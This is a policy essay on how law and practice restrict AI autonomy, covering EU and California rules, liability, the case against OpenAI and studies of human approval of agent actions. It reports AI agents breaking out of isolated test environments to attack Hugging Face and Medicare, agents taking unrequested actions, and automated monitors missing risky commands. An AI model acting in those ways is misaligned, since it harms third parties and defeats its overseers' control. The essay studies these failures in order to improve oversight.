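The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, bans nine practices outright. Those listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the bulk collection of online images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026.

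These bans target harmful practices and have little to do with autonomy. An employer may not use AI to read the emotions of staff even if a manager approves every reading. That makes sense because the practice itself causes the harm, and requiring a manager's approval would not protect staff from it. A ban on machine autonomy makes sense when an act is acceptable only if a person chooses it. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people believe these weapons are such a case.

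Permits are milder because they let companies show that a machine is safe. The California Code of Regulations requires separate permits to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to offer them to the public. A company can gain freedom in stages as evidence builds up. The state can also withdraw part of a permission, as it did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but still allowed them on city streets.

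A permit is useful only to the extent that its test matches the work the system will do. Road tests suit cars fairly well because all cars do much the same thing. A general AI agent may book a flight in the morning and edit a company's accounts in the afternoon, so a regulator would have to guess which tasks to test. Requiring a new permit after every update would suit a product that changes once a year but might stop one that changes every week, even when the update repairs a fault. A regulator could reduce that problem by requiring a new test only when an update gives the agent new powers.

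The AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that US Senator Mark Warner released on 29 June 2026, would create something between a permit system and a register. The law professor Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes it as the first draft federal law on agents' power to act. It covers agents that shop, choose content or change account settings for a user on large online platforms. Companies would have to register these agents with the Federal Trade Commission before the agents could represent anyone. Independent bodies could certify that an agent met the law's duties, and courts would then presume that it had unless the other side showed otherwise. This would reward companies for getting certified, but it would also make it harder for a user to win a case if a certified agent went wrong after an update.

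### Scope limits and companies' own rules

Warner's draft also limits the scope of what an agent may do. An agent could act only within the user's express authorisation, which would have to be "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". It could not hand its authority to another agent without the user's permission. Without that second rule, an agent could get around a spending cap by recruiting ten others, each with a cap of its own.

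Singapore recommends such limits without requiring them. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises companies to decide in advance which tools and data an agent may use and when a person must approve its actions. Voluntary advice is quick to revise, which is useful because agents change fast. But it protects people outside the company least, because a firm has a strong reason to limit how much of its own money an agent spends and less reason to limit how many strangers the agent contacts.

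Companies also write restrictions for themselves. In September 2026, THE Journal reported that Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If OpenAI's agents had reliably followed such a rule in July, they would have given up on their impossible test tasks instead of attacking Hugging Face. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Like Asimov's laws, the code relies on the machine to obey it.

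### Decisions that need a person

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts autonomy more directly than any of these. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A bank's refusal of a loan is a typical example.

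Under the article's three exceptions, a company may let a machine decide when a contract makes this necessary, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the company must protect the person's rights, which may include letting them ask for a human to step in, according to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

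Article 22 fits some harms much better than others. If the pharmacy agent put a patient's request on hold, the delay might affect the patient enough for the article to apply, and the patient could then demand that a pharmacist review the case. This would help a patient who knew the agent had treated them unfairly. It would do little about a common fault, because patients who receive the wrong medicine usually don't know that anything is wrong.

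The word "solely" is also a weak point, because a company may try to escape the article by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The patient or borrower may then be no better off.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider plan to simplify digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, opposes the plan because it would move away from what AK Europa calls a general ban on exclusively automated decisions. An early compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that the member states agreed a negotiating position on the wider plan in October 2026, but talks can't begin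 until the European Parliament has one too. Article 22 therefore still applies in the EU in December 2026. The United Kingdom has replaced its own version with four new articles, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

### The stop control in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anything unexpected, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware that people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

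The article avoids two mistakes that simpler rules make. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which people use it, so autonomy is only one factor. It also requires the system to halt "in a safe state", which partly addresses the worry that stopping may be dangerous. For example, an agent that stopped halfway through renewing a prescription might leave a patient with only one of two medicines that the patient needs to take together.

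The article demands much more for one use, identifying people remotely from their face or another physical trait. The organisation using such a system may not act on a result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Those exceptions cover many of the cases in which a false match would do the most harm. For example, a wrongly identified traveller may spend a night in a cell.

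None of these oversight duties applies yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as medical devices. The law also removed machinery from the list of products whose safety components must meet the full set of high-risk rules, and left the rules for machinery to later legislation. Oversight duties for many industrial robots may therefore start even later.

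According to the Council of the EU's text of the law, one reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to comply were late. That is a fair reason, because a company can't build a control to match a standard that nobody has written. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments only postponed the problem. If the duties are too heavy, the useful response would have been to decide which ones to lighten. The duty to provide a stop control would be a poor candidate, because a stop control is usually easy to add while a developer is still designing the system.

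### Liability after the harm

Liability leaves the machine free to act and makes somebody pay if it does damage. It can lead a company to restrict the machine's autonomy, though it isn't strictly a restriction itself. A pharmacy chain that has to compensate 2,000 patients will consider weekly checks more seriously than one that doesn't.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That excuse is central to the responsibility gap. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, describes it as a simple guardrail for companies that make or use AI.

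AB 316 stops companies from using a machine's autonomy as a defense, but it doesn't make them pay for harm that was truly unforeseeable. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* shows that a defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and how far somebody else was at fault. The maker of Matthias's learning elevator could no longer argue that the elevator acted on its own, but it could still make the more serious argument that no careful engineer would have expected the elevator to act as it did.

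The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further, because injured people don't have to prove that anybody was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product and AI system providers as manufacturers. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, a court may presume that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Without that rule, patients would find it very hard to show what had gone wrong inside an AI agent.

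Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was as safe as people are entitled to expect must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A manufacturer therefore can't easily disclaim responsibility for a dangerous behavior just because the machine learned it after leaving the factory. The executive stranded by the elevator would still get nothing, because the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not missed business.

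Proving a defect may also be hard. A patient given the wrong dose by the pharmacy agent could argue that everyone is entitled to expect the right one. The agent's maker could reply that no agent is perfect and that this one makes fewer harmful routine errors than the pharmacists did. If courts accept the maker's reply, some patients will get no compensation from the maker.

The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, so most agents already in use will stay under the 1985 directive for now. National parliaments have been slow to prepare. By June only Hungary had passed the necessary law (Mondaq, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*). By 4 December Ireland had not published a draft, though the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). In 2025 the Commission withdrew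 a second EU proposal, on civil liability for AI (Ganado Advocates, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has proposed similar strict liability for software, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing a different kind of liability in a lawsuit that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). It is blaming decisions people made before any agent acted, so if a court agrees, there was no responsibility gap in this case.

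OpenAI has said that its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". If someone the agents had harmed brought an ordinary civil case, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from using that as a defence. The company could still dispute whether the attack was foreseeable.

California makes two legal claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One is that the company broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. The other is that its testing was a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Nuisance law usually deals with things like pollution, but it suits this case in one respect, because careless testing can endanger people who have no dealings with the company.

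The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court may count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The request for a court order matters more, because the order could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models and might be much like a scope limit written by a judge.

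According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also points to the safeguards it has strengthened and the reports it has published since July. No court has ruled on the claims. If other laboratories do have the same problem, that wouldn't show that OpenAI behaved carefully, but it would suggest that a rule for all laboratories would be fairer than an order against one and would not have to wait for each of them to have an accident.

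### Whether the law should target harm instead

Some critics would have the law target harm rather than autonomy. The wrong medicine makes a patient just as ill whether a person or a machine sent it, and a rule against sending the wrong medicine covers both. Such a rule also avoids having to define autonomy, which the various scales measure very differently.

For many products this is the better approach, especially where autonomy adds nothing to the harm, or where the harm is small and the company can pay. It works less well for large harms. Suppose each of the 2,000 patients in the pharmacy case had a claim for $200,000, and the chain owned $50 million. A fault that harmed them all would do $400 million of damage, but the chain couldn't lose more than $50 million. If the fault had a 1% chance of occurring each year, it would cost $4 million a year on average, of which the chain would pay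 only $500,000. The chain would therefore have no financial reason to spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that prevented most of the harm. A law requiring the safeguard would fix this. Compulsory insurance might help too, although the insurer would have to estimate the same unknown probability as the regulator.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefer making society more resilient. The Los Angeles Times quotes them comparing AI safety to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, whose goal "wasn't to stop people from driving". The comparison supports their case against a general ban, but traffic laws do restrict how fast and where people may drive, and a speed limit is a scope limit that applies before anyone has crashed.

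### Agency law and software permissions

Another objection is that new rules about autonomy are unnecessary because the law already covers those who act for others. Agency law, which applies to estate agents and company directors, sets out what an agent may do for the person it represents and when that person is responsible for it. Software permissions can enforce these limits by refusing an agent access to anything outside its job.

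In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, the lawyer Matthias Artzt and the AI researcher John deVadoss use the same idea of delegation to argue that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review. The organisation would set the agent's authority in advance, and companies working together would have to agree beforehand on who was responsible for what. This seems a sensible way to assign responsibility, and the pharmacy chain would have little reason to call it unfair. But Artzt and deVadoss also think existing law relies too much on human conduct to assign responsibility this way without further measures. They want human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about matters such as housing and healthcare.

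Software permissions are already restrictions, so this objection is about who should choose them. A shopper who lets an agent spend up to $200 mostly risks their own money, so the law can let them choose the limit. But a pharmacy's patients have no say in what its agent may dispense, which is a reason for the law to set at least the most important limits and leave the rest to the company.

Agency law also assumes an agent who can understand a duty and fear the consequences of breaking it. An estate agent who cheats a client, for example, may lose their licence. Warner's draft would put duties of loyalty on software agents through the companies that provide them, but Goodman warns that keeping these agents loyal is a very hard technical problem, and that even willing companies may not fully control them. Permissions can also fail, as when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face while they were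 supposed to be isolated.

### Harmful users and unrestricted rivals

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who want to do harm can do it through systems with little autonomy, so limits on autonomy do little to stop them.

When the harm comes from a person misusing a tool, there is good reason not to rely on limits to autonomy alone. Laws against fraud, checks on who may use the most dangerous tools, and machines that refuse harmful requests all deal with the user more directly. Some limits to autonomy would still slow a fraudster down. If a tool needed a person's approval for each message, one criminal could no longer send a million of them overnight. But this works only if the criminal can't remove the limits, and someone who runs a model on their own computer often can.

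Competition also makes restriction harder. A company that makes its agent wait for checks may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts its companies may lose those companies to another country. The fear of losing companies has already influenced the law. Raposo recalls that supporters of the EU's postponement spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness. Armies face the same problem with autonomous weapons.

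Within one country, competition is a reason to make a limit compulsory. If every pharmacy chain has to stop its agent for checks, none is put at a disadvantage to its competitors. The rules of a large market can also apply to companies based elsewhere. The EU's product liability rules cover British and Swiss companies that sell software there, and an injured person can also claim against an importer. A company that moved abroad would escape the rules only by giving up its EU customers.

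Harm can also cross borders without any sale. An agent undergoing tests in one country can break into a computer in another, as the Australian Medicare case showed, and the victim's government may have little power over the developer. Governments where developers work then have to act, but they also have the most to lose if developers leave. California attracted $366 billion in venture capital linked to the industry in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued OpenAI, but it asked the court for better safeguards, which is far less likely to drive the industry away than a ban.

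How much a rival gains by ignoring a restriction also depends on the restriction. A pharmacy chain that skipped the weekly checks would save about 210 hours of work a year, which is unlikely to win it many customers. It would also run a much larger risk of having to compensate 2,000 patients. A developer that ignored a pause on the most advanced AI might gain a lead that nobody else could close. Countries can therefore adopt limits on their own when rivals would gain little by ignoring them, but they have good reason to seek an agreement first when rivals could gain a lot.

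## How to check that human approval prevents harm

Human approval is probably the first restriction people consider, since it is the obvious remedy if the danger comes from choices that nobody has approved. It prevents harm only if people refuse the harmful choices, and a regulator can measure how often they do.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people refuse dangerous permission requests. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which they used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the wording of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous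 ran, even if the tester approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI model checks each action and blocks those that look risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that auto mode let through, so using both would have blocked 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

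In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are presumably harmless, so that figure proves little by itself. More worryingly, testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well early and late in a session.

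Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

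This comparison is much weaker than the experiment. Anthropic doesn't report assigning sessions to the two modes at random, so people who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and the 6.3% is a share of flagged sessions, not of all sessions.

The testers in the experiment weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database was ruined. People guarding their own work might refuse more often. Anthropic also gains from fewer interruptions, because customers can leave its agent running for longer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on a programming blog, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming things but points out that the automated check would still miss 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of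 how well auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

The automated check's success depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had overstepped. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which it missed as many as 81%. So the 89% doesn't show that automated checks are reliable in general. But the check's failures don't make the human testers more reliable, and the command they missed was meant to be obvious.

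### Why people approve what they should refuse

Fatigue is the simplest explanation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on a setting that approves everything, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Experienced users of Claude Code also turn on automatic approval more often than new ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to show that asking for approval of more actions can make a system less safe. That result doesn't come from observing people, but it is consistent with the fall from 17% to 5%.

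Many requests also contain too little information. In 31 of the 290 reports, people approved a command without being able to see what it would do to their files. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. A pharmacist who sees only a drug name, a dose and an "approve" button has a similar problem, because the drug may interact dangerously with another medicine the patient takes.

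Even with enough information, people may trust a machine's suggestion over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. For example, a pharmacist might notice an unusually high dose, assume that the agent has read a letter from the specialist, and approve the dose. The same bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Being careful in general doesn't seem to prevent this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, but the difference could be chance. It was 70% for developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43% for those who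 didn't. These are volunteers describing their own habits. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning pharmacists about the dangers is therefore unlikely to be enough.

The last cause takes years to appear. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied the people who supervise automated factories, power plants and aircraft. Their skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched a machine for years may be inexperienced by the time it fails. Handling a failure also tends to take more skill than normal operation. A pharmacy might not notice the problem at first, because its first supervisors would have learned the work by doing it, but their successors might never have renewed a prescription themselves.

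Bainbridge also doubted that people can watch for rare faults. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A company usually automates a decision because the machine makes it better than the operator, then asks the same operator to judge whether the machine is right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is too strong when errors are easy to recognise once somebody looks, as with a tenfold overdose, but it fits when a machine uses more information than its supervisor can follow.

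### Green on laws that require oversight

Governments have nevertheless written human oversight into many laws. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and guidelines. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials could use their own discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that the evidence does not support relying on any of these approaches for protection.

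A token signature may be enough to escape the first kind of rule. Discretion helps only if people know when to overrule the machine, and they are often bad at judging this. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrule algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, but often to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

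Rules that call for "meaningful" oversight usually require the overseer to understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. But explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of this bias, but awareness may not be enough to overcome it.

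Green also objects that oversight rules make bad algorithms look acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in a risk score, but it let judges use the score in sentencing on the understanding that they would exercise discretion. Green argues that the court should have dealt with the errors and bias directly, because there was little evidence that a judge's discretion would correct them.

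Research on people working with machines gives some support to this pessimism. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them brought gains where the AI was no better than people. So if the pharmacy agent makes fewer routine errors than pharmacists, their corrections could remove some errors but introduce others.

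Most of Green's evidence is about predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas a pharmacist can compare a dose with the prescription. Green also mentions a child welfare service in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So the review doesn't prove that approval always fails, but it does support Green's proposal that an agency should have to show by experiment that its staff can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do so.

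### Elish on who takes the blame

When approval fails to prevent harm, the person who gave it may take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, and people still think the technology is sound.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed the partial meltdown on human error. But the control room gave the operators misleading information about the cooling water, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with a clogged pipe. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the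 local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and the safety driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

The blame had some basis, since the safety driver may have been watching a television programme at the time. Elish objects to how much of it fell on one person, when research had long shown that people are bad at taking over from a machine at the last moment. Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed instead. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had traced them to the software. A few famous accidents can't show how often a human operator takes too much of the blame.

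At the pharmacy, one pharmacist might sign off all of the roughly 270 renewals the agent prepares each day. If a patient died from a common fault, the chain could use the pharmacist's signature to show who had approved the medicine. The responsibility gap would appear to be closed, but the pharmacist might have had only a few seconds to prevent the death. It would be fairer to hold the chain responsible for the pace it set.

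### The pharmacy agent under human approval

Suppose pharmacists must approve every renewal and they catch 13.6% of the harmful ones. That figure comes from Anthropic's measurement of people approving computer commands, and is used here only to illustrate the arithmetic. Without approval, the hypothetical agent's expected harm is 30 patients a year, 20 of them due to the 1% chance of a common fault.

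If each catch stops only one error, approval removes 13.6% of the harm and leaves about 26 patients harmed (30 × 0.864), compared with 20 under a ban. Pharmacists would have to catch more than a third of the harmful renewals to do better than the ban, and 60% to match the 12 patients harmed under the weekly scope limit.

Fewer patients are harmed if the first catch also halts the agent until somebody finds the cause. Routine errors still harm 8.6 patients, but pharmacists have many chances to notice a repeated fault. If each harmful renewal has an independent 13.6% chance of being caught, the average number of patients harmed before the first catch is (1 − 0.136) ÷ 0.136, or about 6, instead of 2,000. With a 1% chance of the fault, that adds less than a tenth of a patient a year, and the total falls to about 9. Even a 5% catch rate would bring the total below 10.

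| How approval works | Routine errors | Expected harm from a common fault | Total patients harmed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Each catch stops one error | 8.6 | 17.3 | 26 |
| The first catch halts the agent | 8.6 | 0.06 | 9 |
| The first catch halts the agent, but half of all faults look correct to every pharmacist | 8.6 | 10 | 19 |

As the last row shows, nearly all the benefit depends on the catches being independent. Pharmacists learn from the same textbooks and may all accept the same plausible mistake. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether catches are independent, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Everyone may have a 13.6% chance of noticing, or about one person in seven may read the requests while the rest never do. In the second case, a branch with a single pharmacist would probably never catch the fault, however often it recurred.

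Approval also takes more time than the scope limit. At 30 seconds each, 100,000 approvals would take about 830 hours a year, compared with about 210 for the weekly checks. And 30 seconds may not be long enough for a pharmacist to check what they are approving.

### The case for keeping a person

The best reason to keep human approval is that people do much better when the question deserves their attention. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3% of its requests to run a particular command. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger. It does show that people don't approve everything a machine proposes.

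In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people blocked far more than 13.6%. The participants, 113 Americans from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action saw short, plain-language descriptions that included any money involved, and they blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions. Many of the actions they allowed were fairly harmless. Most of these participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only about one in five let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

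In another group, an AI model approved some actions itself and referred the rest to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. The model had referred all seven of these actions, so any that went ahead did so because a participant let them through. A third group set rules in advance for each kind of action, such as spending money or deleting files. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, and the group blocked only about 40% overall. All three groups felt highly in control, so a supervisor's sense of control is poor evidence that supervision works.

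The simulated day took only a couple of minutes and nobody's money was at stake, so the 59.6% figure might not hold over a working week. The two experiments also used very different actions, but they suggest that a person who can understand a short list of requests is a better safeguard than one facing a stream of technical commands.

People may also notice things that an automated check will miss. Anthropic's check is a Claude model, so it could miss the same things as the agent it supervises. The testers' six extra catches suggest that people had only a small advantage in spotting obvious dangers, but it might be larger for unusual ones. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. Its software also returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

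Besides catching errors, approval can be meant to ensure that a person makes certain decisions, such as which patients go without a scarce medicine. A better automated check doesn't achieve that, and neither does a pharmacist who clicks "approve" without reading.

### When approval works

Requests for approval should be few and important. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reserving case-by-case approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, because approval becomes rubber-stamping when there are too many requests. Similarly, about 65% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues would like an agent to check with them before it changes critical or security-sensitive code.

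Suppose, again with invented figures, that the riskiest 5% of the pharmacy's renewals contain half of the harmful routine errors, and that pharmacists catch 60% of those errors by spending five minutes on each of these renewals. Routine harm would fall from 10 patients to 7, and the work would take about 420 hours. Glancing at every renewal would reduce routine harm only to 8.6 patients and take about 830 hours. The chain would still need its weekly checks, because a common fault might affect only ordinary renewals. With both measures, about 9 patients would still be harmed, and the work would take about 630 hours.

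The person approving needs enough time and real authority to refuse. Pharmacists often lack the time already. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* lists high workload and fatigue among the causes of dispensing errors, whose rate can exceed 1%. A pharmacy chain that judges its pharmacists by how many renewals they approve an hour, or makes them justify refusals but not approvals, pushes them to approve. It could instead show them the patient's whole record and ask for their own decision before revealing the agent's. Green cites experiments in which deciding first improved people's use of an algorithm's advice.

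Some failures happen too fast for a human to approve a response. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she favored automatic shutdown.

A regulator should also require evidence that the approvals work. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that needs testing. The pharmacy chain could plant fake renewals containing known errors among the real ones. If a pharmacist approved one, the chain's software would cancel it before any medicine went out. With 100 planted errors and a true catch rate of 13.6%, the measured rate would usually fall within about seven percentage points of the true rate. The chain should also count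 how often pharmacists refuse correct renewals, since someone who refused everything would catch every error. It should spread the planted errors through the day and vary their type, because a pharmacist might notice a wrong dose at nine in the morning but miss a dangerous drug combination at five in the afternoon.

Planted errors may also help pharmacists stay alert by giving them something to find. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because its operators would stop trusting it. The chain could reduce that risk by telling pharmacists that it plants errors and showing them afterwards which ones it planted. It shouldn't use the results to punish individuals for missing errors because of a pace that the chain set.

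Finally, the agent should halt when a pharmacist catches an error, because halting reduces the expected harm from 26 patients to 9. It can't halt at every refusal, though. If pharmacists refused 3% of renewals, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse its requests, the agent would stop about eight times a day, and the staff would soon find a way around the rule. Before the agent halts, a second pharmacist could confirm that the error was real and could have harmed the patient. If pharmacists caught 13.6% of routine errors of that kind, those errors would halt the agent only once or twice a year.
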